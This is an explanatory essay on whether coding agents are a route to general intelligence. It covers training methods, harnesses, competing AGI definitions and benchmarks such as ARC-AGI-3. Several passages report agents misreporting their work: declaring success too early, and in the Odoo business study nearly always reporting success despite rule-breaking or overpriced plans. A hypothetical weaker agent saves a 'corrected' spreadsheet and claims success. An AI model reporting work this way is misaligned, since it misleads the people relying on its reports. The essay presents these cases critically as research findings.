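# Code generation and the other capabilities needed for general intelligence

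## The question and its background

A coding agent is an AI system that writes computer code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. At the end of 2026, coding agents are among the most capable AI systems, and people also use them for tasks other than writing software, such as sorting files, analysing data, running experiments and sending invoices. Some researchers and companies see them as the main route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but here it means ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks people can do, including learning new ones. Others think coding skill is one part of AGI, or that it leads away from AGI. The disagreement depends partly on how companies build and train these systems.

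### From language model to coding agent

Every coding agent of this kind contains a language model, a neural network that predicts text. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Pre-training, the first stage of training, needs only a very large amount of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the average of −log p, which raises the probability the model gives to the real text. To generate new text, the software picks a token from the model's prediction, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again.

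The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that builds coding models, documents the process in unusual detail. It describes two models, the smaller of which has 33.4 billion parameters. Poolside pre-trained each on more than 30 trillion tokens. After pre-training, a model can plausibly continue a program or an essay, but it has no particular tendency to finish a task. So Poolside next trained its models on worked examples, including recordings of another model solving programming tasks. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely.

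For this last stage, Poolside used only checkable rewards, which are training signals that a computer calculates automatically. Software has many of these because programmers write tests for their own work. Poolside turns commits, the recorded changes in public software projects, into tasks. The model gets the project as it stood before the change and a description of the problem, but not the tests that came with the real change. The pipeline keeps a task only if the real change passes those tests and an empty answer fails them. After further quality filters, about 236,000 commits yielded some 30,000 to 60,000 tasks. An attempt scores 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A malformed command, or quitting almost at once, scores −0.1.

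The model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares them with one another. Attempt *i* gets an advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − bᵢ, where rᵢ is its reward and bᵢ is the average reward of the other attempts, weighted by their length. Suppose one of four equally long attempts passes. Its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. This works without anyone identifying which lines of code were good, but someone has to write a test, and for many kinds of work no test exists.

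A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it inputs, manages its memory and gives it tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running a program. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body, and thinks the body is the weaker of the two. He describes a harness that split a new feature for his web app into ten subtasks and worked through them one at a time, although most could have run in parallel.

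The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had noticed the same thing a year earlier. In *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in September 2025, he compared three coding products that could all run the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and found wide gaps between them. He wrote that one felt "borderline drunk at the wheel". These are one user's impressions, not measurements, but they make it risky to attribute a coding agent's failure to the model. Models and agents are also increasingly developed together. For example, Poolside runs its reinforcement learning inside the same harness that it ships to customers.

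The context window is the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once. Poolside trained its smaller model on passages of about 4,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 128,000, and finally extended the window to 256,000, the length of a long book. Lambert gave coding agents an archive of his own writing so that they could find references for new posts. The archive is about 400,000 tokens long, so an agent with a 256,000-token window would have to search it piece by piece and keep what it learned in the window or in a file.

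### Where coding agents stand in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse where no automatic check exists. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*,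 2026). Everyday work inside AI companies also looks harder for models than METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Four positions

In the last days of 2025, some technology commentators on the social network X concluded that AGI had arrived. *A Conflict of AI Visions* (RealClearBooks, 2026) attributes this to a series of updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which let it finish complex programming work with far less supervision. Better programming alone would not have led them to call it AGI, but code and typed commands can control nearly everything a computer does, so an agent that uses them reliably can take on nearly any work that people do at a computer.

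In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked for the US government for part of 2025, said he believed coding agents now met "some definitions" of AGI. He argued from his own experience, having used them within a month to automate his invoices, replicate three machine-learning papers and build a model that predicts US corn yields. *AGI is Here* uses the phrase "minimum viable AGI" and attributes at least some of the remaining failures to harnesses more than to models. The writer Robin Sloan, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in January, attributes the generality to the language model itself. Sloan argues that earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, had one purpose each, while training on a vast store of human writing made a wide range of actions possible.

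Ball's list is good evidence of breadth but weaker evidence of generality, because Ball chose every project and judged every result. He admits that figuring out what to type is the hard part, and that agents tend to claim success too early.

People can look at the same agents and conclude that code is one component among several. *AGI is Here* itself lists what many expect of "the whole thing": continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training has ended), the transfer of learning from one kind of task to another, perception through all the senses, and a robot body. Anyone who reserves the term AGI for the whole thing will call today's coding agent a part of it, so the disagreement is partly about a word. The factual question is whether the missing parts take fairly little extra work once a strong coding agent exists, or whether each needs its own breakthrough.

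Poolside's founders, Warner and Kant, have bet that a model that masters software development will also gain the other capabilities general intelligence needs. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, they call the mastery of long, many-step software projects "the fastest path to AGI". They argue that building a large system takes a model of the world, reasoning, planning and the weighing of alternatives, and that a machine that learns these for software will have them for other tasks. They plan to assist developers first, then let anyone build software, then extend the abilities to all other fields. The title of their May 2025 episode of the podcast Chain of Thought, *First Code, Then AGI*, reflects this order, which Kant also described to the World Economic Forum.

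The company's technical report gives a more exact reason, that code "is the most general medium for expressing and verifying solutions to structured problems". This covers only structured problems, but the report extends it to "all knowledge tasks", which include tasks for which nobody has a test suite, such as designing an evaluation that METR's staff would find useful. Lambert claims less. He thinks coding is arguably the last general domain in which most people can still watch models improve, and he expects coding agents to spread into other computer work. Both of his claims could be true even if mastery of code never led to general intelligence.

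OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running it and reading the results, which is what coding agents do. If these agents came to do enough of the research, they might discover how to gain the capabilities they lack, and their narrow starting point would hardly matter. Poolside's agents already routinely design and run experiments, monitor training runs and analyse the results. In September, Willison (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, is OpenAI's "new AGI". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the acceleration by calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. An obvious weak point in automating research is the choice of what to investigate,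 since a new research direction may take years to prove itself and provides little feedback for reinforcement learning in the meantime.

Some people think language models are the wrong approach altogether. *Is Claude Code A False Positive?* argues that text suits computers perfectly, which is why people first ran them by typed commands, and that an agent trained on many programs will therefore look like AGI when it works on a computer. The physical world is organised differently, and the essay favours world models instead, which are systems that predict how an environment will change. The Decoder reports that a growning number of AI researchers regard the large companies' language models as a dead end and want new architectures. The best known of these critics is probably Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous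 Machine Intelligence* puts a world model at the centre of its design.

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, doubts that agents can easily be made reliable even at coding. Raising reliability from 90% to 99% cuts failures from ten in a hundred to one. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) argues that this step is as hard as everything before it, and that the step to 99.9% is just as hard again. He is not writing about AGI, but if he is right, the biggest setback would be to the plan to automate research, which needs agents to work for long stretches with nobody checking.

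### Sufficient, necessary or useful

People on all sides tend to conflate three questions. Is skill at code sufficient for general intelligence, so that a system that mastered it would also have the other capabilities required, or could easily get them? Is it necessary? Is it a useful step toward general intelligence?

The first question is the ambitious one. Those who say AGI is here come close to answering yes for any task done on a computer, and Warner and Kant answer yes by arguing that coding ability transfers to other tasks. Completing a programming task, however long, does little to settle the question. The evidence would have to come from tasks unlike the ones in training.

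A mind can be generally intelligent without being able to program, as most people are. A machine does need the ability in a limited sense, because programming is one of the cognitive tasks people do and a general system should be able to do it. The companies care about code as a route to general intelligence, and even Poolside's founders call it the fastest path, which leaves room for slower ones.

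The claim that code generation is a useful step toward general intelligence is the weakest of the three and the hardest to deny. Automated research requires no stronger claim. Even a researcher who believes that language models are a dead end can accept it and use a coding agent to build a different kind of system to replace them.

Sufficiency is also hard to test, because the leading coding systems have never learned from code alone. Claude Code runs Anthropic's general-purpose models. According to Lambert, GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's 2025 coding model, was a slightly modified version of the general GPT-5. The OpenAI models that beat every human team at the 2025 finals of the leading university programming contest were general reasoning models with no special training for the event. Poolside's founders wrote of a model "entirely oriented towards software development", but raw code made up only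 30.6% of the pre-training mix for the company's smaller model. Web pages made up 25.2%, synthetic text and text mixed with code together 25.4%, and mathematics 9.0%. The rest was general knowledge, papers, books and instructions.

Poolside had practical reasons for using varied training data. It trained about 60 small models on different mixtures and found that code data improved coding, while conversation and general knowledge improved commonsense reasoning. It then tuned the mixture mainly for coding and mathematics and tried it on a model with 3 billion parameters. The score rose by 43% on one coding benchmark and by 25% on a mathematics benchmark outside the tuning targets. Scores fell on all four tests that Poolside groups under common sense, by up to 6.8%. So a "specialised" model is still trained on general data, with more emphasis on some skills, and when a coding agent does well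 at something far from programming, the web pages in its training data may be the reason.

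## Which capacities general intelligence is said to need

How much a strong coding agent still lacks depends on what general intelligence includes, and researchers have never agreed on that. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2026 paper, coined the term independently in 2001. The book that took Legg's phrase as its title defined AGI partly by the ability to learn to solve problems that a system did not know about when it was built.

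The meaning of AGI has since narrowed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Coding agents work in that setting, so claims that AGI has arrived are partly due to the narrower definition.

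OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition describes results but lists no capacities, so it does little to show what a coding agent is missing. Three other approaches are more useful. Hendrycks and his co-authors list ten abilities taken from human intelligence tests, Google DeepMind lists ten faculties and proposes to compare machines with a sample of people, and François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

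### Ten abilities from intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. The theory has three levels, with a general factor called *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, and derived ten abilities from the rest. Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system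 that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
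| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

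GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a profile no healthy adult has. In retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas fluently and none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

Equal weights have odd effects at the lower levels of the list. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat or moving a mouse pointer quickly. The sample planning question is a 14-day trip through three European cities. GPT-5 got full marks for planning, but that is little evidence of whether it could plan a year of research. Understanding what other people know and believe is worth 2 points. Programming is not on the list, so a coding agent's main skill earns points only through the reasoning and mathematics it involves.

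The scores are also old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. In principle anyone could score a newer model, because the definition specifies tasks and lets people assess them by hand with the best tests available. However, this flexibility means two assessors could reach different totals.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the list with one advantage. The ten abilities were set before the scores, so nobody can drop the ones that a favoured system fails. But it points out that the definition omits autonomous action and leaves open whether succeeding when prompted is enough. Covering ten areas also does not guarantee that a system can cope with something new.

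### How much depends on the averaging

GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of its scores on ten abilities: 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. A high score on one ability therefore offsets a low score on another. If GPT-5's mathematics score fell from 100% to 0% and its long-term memory score rose from 0% to 100%, its total would still be 57%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system without memory is not general, however good its average. Fourati therefore combines the scores with the generalized mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

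Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions of 1. When p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of p give low scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

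GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0, because one of the ten numbers is 0. To avoid that, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. The product is then

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁹

and its tenth root is about 0.15, or 15%. Fourati reports 16%, having started from a total of 58% where the published table has 57%.

Fourati's main measure is the average of Mₚ over every p from −1 to 1. For GPT-5, Mₚ is 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and practically zero at p = −0.5. It averages about 46% between 0 and 1 and about 1% between −1 and 0, which gives the overall average of 24% that Fourati reports. For GPT-4, Mₚ is 27% at p = 1 and the overall average is 7%.

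GPT-5's 24% comes from the same scores, give or take a point, and not from a new measurement. Fourati gave half the weight to formulas in which a single zero pulls the result to or near zero. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would have given GPT-5 about 46%.

The stricter formulas also depend heavily on how one divides the mind into abilities. The standard list of 16 broad abilities has one entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as two abilities. Merging them again turns GPT-5's scores of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval into a single 20%. The arithmetic mean then rises from 57% to 61% and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%, although the model is the same. A real improvement can raise the geometric mean just as much. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. On the published scores, that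 change adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and again raises the geometric mean to 54%.

Fourati also applies geometric means within each ability. This lowers GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to about 1%, because the model got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words. Fourati concludes that the published scores are inflated. But the formula seems too strict, since it gives a perfect transcriber almost no credit for hearing.

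Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles (about 18% and 10%). This is weak support, because there is no particular reason for percentages from unrelated tests to agree. Justifying a low p would require evidence that a weak ability holds back the others in the tasks that matter.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues think that earlier schemes, including the one by Hendrycks, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own taxonomy starts with eight basic faculties:

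- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its control over it
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic ones at once.

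The two lists of ten overlap only in part. Social cognition is a whole faculty on DeepMind's list, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind 2 points. Metacognition is also on DeepMind's list but has no counterpart among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. DeepMind's researchers leave out speed and want to measure it separately, since it depends partly on hardware. They include code in small entries, with reading it under perception, writing it under generation, and picking up a new programming language under learning.

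In the proposed test, the AI system first attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an outside party should check them. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

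The result is a profile with ten entries and no overall score, which avoids the argument about averages. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues write that a system lagging behind humans on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means falling below the median, this standard is harsh, because half of all people are below the median on any given faculty and most must be below it on at least one of the ten.

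So far, the published profiles describe only hypothetical systems, and much of the taxonomy lacks good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half of the taxonomy.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind want to test the whole system, including its tools, because companies increasingly build the parts together and outsiders cannot separate them. A coding agent that keeps notes in files could then get credit for memory even if its model remembers nothing. They admit that this can go too far, since a test that lets a system look up a historical date on the internet measures its ability to search. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, chose narrow tasks partly to prevent such workarounds.

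### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different kind of definition in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, regardless of the skills it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later co-founded, describes AGI in its report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

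The reasoning is that developers can give a machine almost any particular skill if they have enough training data, as they did with Go. According to the foundation, current reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying model already knows it well and a computer can check the answers exactly. Programming meets both conditions, so success at it is poor evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar things. A system trained at enormous expense on every job people do at a computer, but unable to pick up a new one, could satisfy OpenAI's charter and would fail Chollet's definition.

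A test of learning has to use tasks that the system has not practised, and this has become difficult. The foundation's first two benchmarks were puzzles with coloured grids, in which the solver had to infer a rule from a few examples. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts, much as companies do with code. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly identified the colour each number stood for, although the prompt did not include this information.

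ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so reflexes do not matter. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning.

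The foundation describes four abilities that a player needs:

- exploration, or acting in order to get information
- modelling, or turning what one has seen into predictions about what will happen
- goal-setting, or working out what to aim for
- planning and execution, including changing course when a plan fails

The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also tested the games with random play and accepted a level only if random play beat it no more than once in 10,000 tries, though tutorial levels could be easier.

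For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. If an even number finished, it is the higher of the two middle values. An earlier version used the second-best player's count. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the change makes the baseline less sensitive to one lucky run.

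The score is called relative human action efficiency. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose the median person finishes a level in 10 actions. An AI that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 40 scores about 6%. The ratio is squared to penalize trial and error. Without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%. In official runs, the foundation stops the AI at five times the human action count, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for using fewer actions than people do. The printed formula squares the cap too, which would allow a score of 132%, but the report gives the maximum as 115%.

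Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth, it gets (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. The final score is the average over all games.

The Decoder pointed out that this puts people and machines on different scales, since the human 100% refers to games that somebody solved, while the machine's percentage also reflects efficiency. The score also counts only moves in the game, so an AI can reason between moves for any length of time and at any cost without losing points. The formula leaves out the efficiency of the AI's training, which may have used more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

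In March 2026 the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how its harness preserved its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. After its release, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

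The warning is reasonable. Astra learns unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do, measured in moves, which is strong evidence that it meets one important part of Chollet's definition. But the definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, including learning a language, a trade or how to get along with a new colleague. Most people's attempts at an ARC-AGI-3 game last a few minutes, and the games don't involve conversation or require players to remember anything the following week.

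### Whether a machine needs human faculties

Both lists of ten are based on people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a serious weakness in any faculty on their list would leave a system unable to do some things most people can do. A system that cannot plan, for example, would probably struggle with long tasks. They acknowledge that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They also think some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, which already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

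Someone who was blind but perfect at everything else would lose at least the 10 points for visual processing, and so would fall short of general intelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues score it. With Fourati's geometric mean, one zero and nine perfect scores come to 25%. Few people would accept either result as a measure of a blind person's general intelligence. A missing faculty can be compatible with general intelligence, at least when other abilities and tools provide another way to do most of the same things.

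A strength can compensate for a weakness only if it provides another way to do the same task. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and a coding agent can write a program to do the sum. But skill at calculus does not help a system recall what a user told it yesterday if nothing stored the conversation. Averaging capability scores treats both cases alike, while using their geometric mean assumes that no weakness can be worked around. Assessing a coding agent therefore requires checking which of its missing abilities code can replace.

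People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Fourati takes this as a sign that abilities depend on each other, but machines need not follow the same pattern. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models' scores on four AI benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. This fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are not many, but the drop suggests that AI abilities have become less closely related as models have improved.

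Researchers can also build a list from the failures of machines. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on current systems and found five recurring gaps: keeping track of a changing state, pursuing goals without outside direction, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning from experience. Memory and learning also appear in DeepMind's taxonomy, and memory storage is GPT-5's only zero in the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues. This agreement makes memory and learning better candidates for real requirements than a capacity such as a sense of rhythm.

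Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. She expects similar limits in machines. Poolside's small models partly fit her view, since a training mixture tuned for code and mathematics made them worse at common sense.

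Her argument is strongest against the idea of a single power that solves every problem. It is weaker against a definition based on the range of tasks people can do, because adults manage that range despite any compromises in their brains. A machine might also avoid some of the trade-offs by using separate components for different kinds of problem. It would then need something to choose between the components and pass work from one to another. A coding agent could plausibly do this, since it can already start other programs and read their results.

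## How a coding agent works, and how far its skill carries over

A coding agent mostly starts programs and reads their results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model usually runs in a data centre, while the harness runs on a separate computer that holds the files. The model can therefore read only the parts of a file that the harness sends it.

### One task, step by step

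Suppose a shop's sales team and its accountants each keep a spreadsheet of March orders. The sales team lists 412 orders worth $418,250, and the accountants list 409 worth $402,900. The owner asks a coding agent to explain the $15,350 difference.

The agent first lists the files, prints the column names and looks at the first few rows. Each sheet has an order number, a date and an amount, so the agent proposes to match the orders by number, find those that appear in only one sheet, and compare the amounts of the rest. It writes a short Python program to do this, and the harness runs it.

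The program crashes because one amount is "1,250 USD", which Python cannot convert to a number. The harness adds the error message to the model's next input, and the model revises the program to remove commas and letters before converting each amount.

The second run finishes without an error but finds no matching orders. The sales team's sheet stores order 417 as a number, while the accountants' sheet stores it as the text "00417", and Python treats the two as different. This mistake is harder to catch because there is no error message, so the agent has to notice that two lists of the same shop's orders should overlap.

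After another revision, 405 orders match. Seven orders worth $11,900 are only in the sales team's sheet, and four worth $2,300 are only in the accountants' sheet. The accountants subtracted refunds, so their total for the matched orders is $5,750 lower. Since 11,900 − 2,300 + 5,750 = 15,350, the agent has accounted for the whole difference.

The agent now has to decide whether to stop. The owner probably also wants to know which total is right. All seven of the sales team's extra orders date from 31 March. They belong in March if the shop counts a sale when the customer orders, but may belong in April if it counts a sale when the money arrives. Neither sheet includes the shop's rule. A good agent would point this out and ask, while a worse one would pick a rule, run its program without errors, save a "corrected" spreadsheet and report success.

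Real agents make similar mistakes. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, describe a model that had to calculate yearly growth from a workbook. It mistook the formula text in some cells for missing data and threw away values it needed. On another task, calculating what share of clicks led to a view of the store, it divided the wrong way round and got rates above 100%. During training, the model sometimes failed to stop, repeating a malformed command until its context window was full. Whether an agent gets stuck like this depends partly on the harness, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compared 35 releases of agent harnesses using the same model.

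### Code as a medium of action

Many agents can only choose from a fixed set of tools. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent with four tools, for reading a balance and for depositing, withdrawing and transferring money. To find every customer whose balance is below $100, this agent would have to check the accounts one at a time. A coding agent can write a few lines of code that check them all. It can also install software its designers never thought of, or write a tool and keep it for later.

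An early test of this idea was CodeAct, an agent by Wang and colleagues that acts by writing Python. Ivanov and colleagues report that its success rate on non-coding tasks was 20% higher than when the model named its tools in plain text or in JSON, a structured data format. Later systems extended the approach. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) surveys agents that use code to control robots, operate graphical interfaces and call other software.

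The argument that code is a fully general medium begins with the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, such a machine can carry out any procedure a person could by following exact rules. Given enough memory, Python can do everything a Turing machine can. So if a task can be reduced to exact rules, however many, some Python program can perform it.

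Part of the argument that coding agents can take on nearly any work done at a computer is that programs can use banks, calendars, laboratory instruments and other AI models through their software interfaces. An agent can also run its program to see at once whether it works, and an error message often identifies the faulty line.

The programming language is fully general, but the agent still has to find the right program. A home computer from 1980 could also run a fully general language, within the limits of its small memory, and nobody thought it was intelligent. For any share, there is a one-line program that prints next Friday's closing price, but nobody knows which program it is.

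In the spreadsheet task, moving the seven orders to April is as easy to program as leaving them in March. The agent doesn't know which month the shop's accounting rules require, and being better at Python will not supply that fact. Code can help if the rule is somewhere a program can reach, such as in an email. If the accountant is the only one who knows it, the agent has to ask her.

Some experiments vary how much information an agent has without changing its ability to program. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), agents write programs that plan a robot's actions in a simulated environment. In the main setting, they have to learn how the environment behaves by interacting with it. In another, they can read its source code, so they have much less to find out.

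*Code as Agent Harness* argues that code can connect an agent to the other parts of a system but does not replace them. For example, an agent that operates a website may also need software to interpret the screen, a model of what the user wants and a system of permissions.

### When the program runs and the answer is wrong

Ivanov and colleagues tested whether a coding agent could run a business. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that many firms use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent got a command line, a password for the database and a few basic examples of how Odoo stores data, but no full manual. In one task, it had to supply one customer with 40 chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000 and another with 30 chairs within 10 days for at most $9,000. It also had to keep a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program then compared the database with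 the correct result.

The researchers tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on increasingly difficult scenarios. On ten easy ones, such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent with Claude reliably scored above 80%. As the number of constraints grew, it first found plans that worked but cost too much, and then began to break the rules.

Several failures had little to do with programming skill. A company policy allowed orders only from American suppliers, and the database had a field for each supplier's country. Instead of using that field, the agent wrote a filter that accepted suppliers with words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names. In another task, it had to scrap some water-damaged circuit boards, which were in the warehouse. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a storage location of that name, found nothing and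 concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

The agent nearly always reported success. Odoo rejected commands with wrong field names, but it accepted expensive plans and orders that broke company policy. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code made this worse, because it taught the models to consider a task complete once the program runs. That is plausible, but they did not compare these models with models trained differently. Newer models would probably do better on the same scenarios, though Odoo still wouldn't warn them about bad business decisions.

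Zhu and Cai (2026) found the same imbalance across the wider field in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026 on agents that use software, robots and laboratory equipment. The evidence that agents can act on more things was stronger than the evidence that anyone can check the results. They describe the agent's loop as "easy to draw and hard to validate". They think a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger model clicking through someone's account.

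### Training on code and getting better at something else

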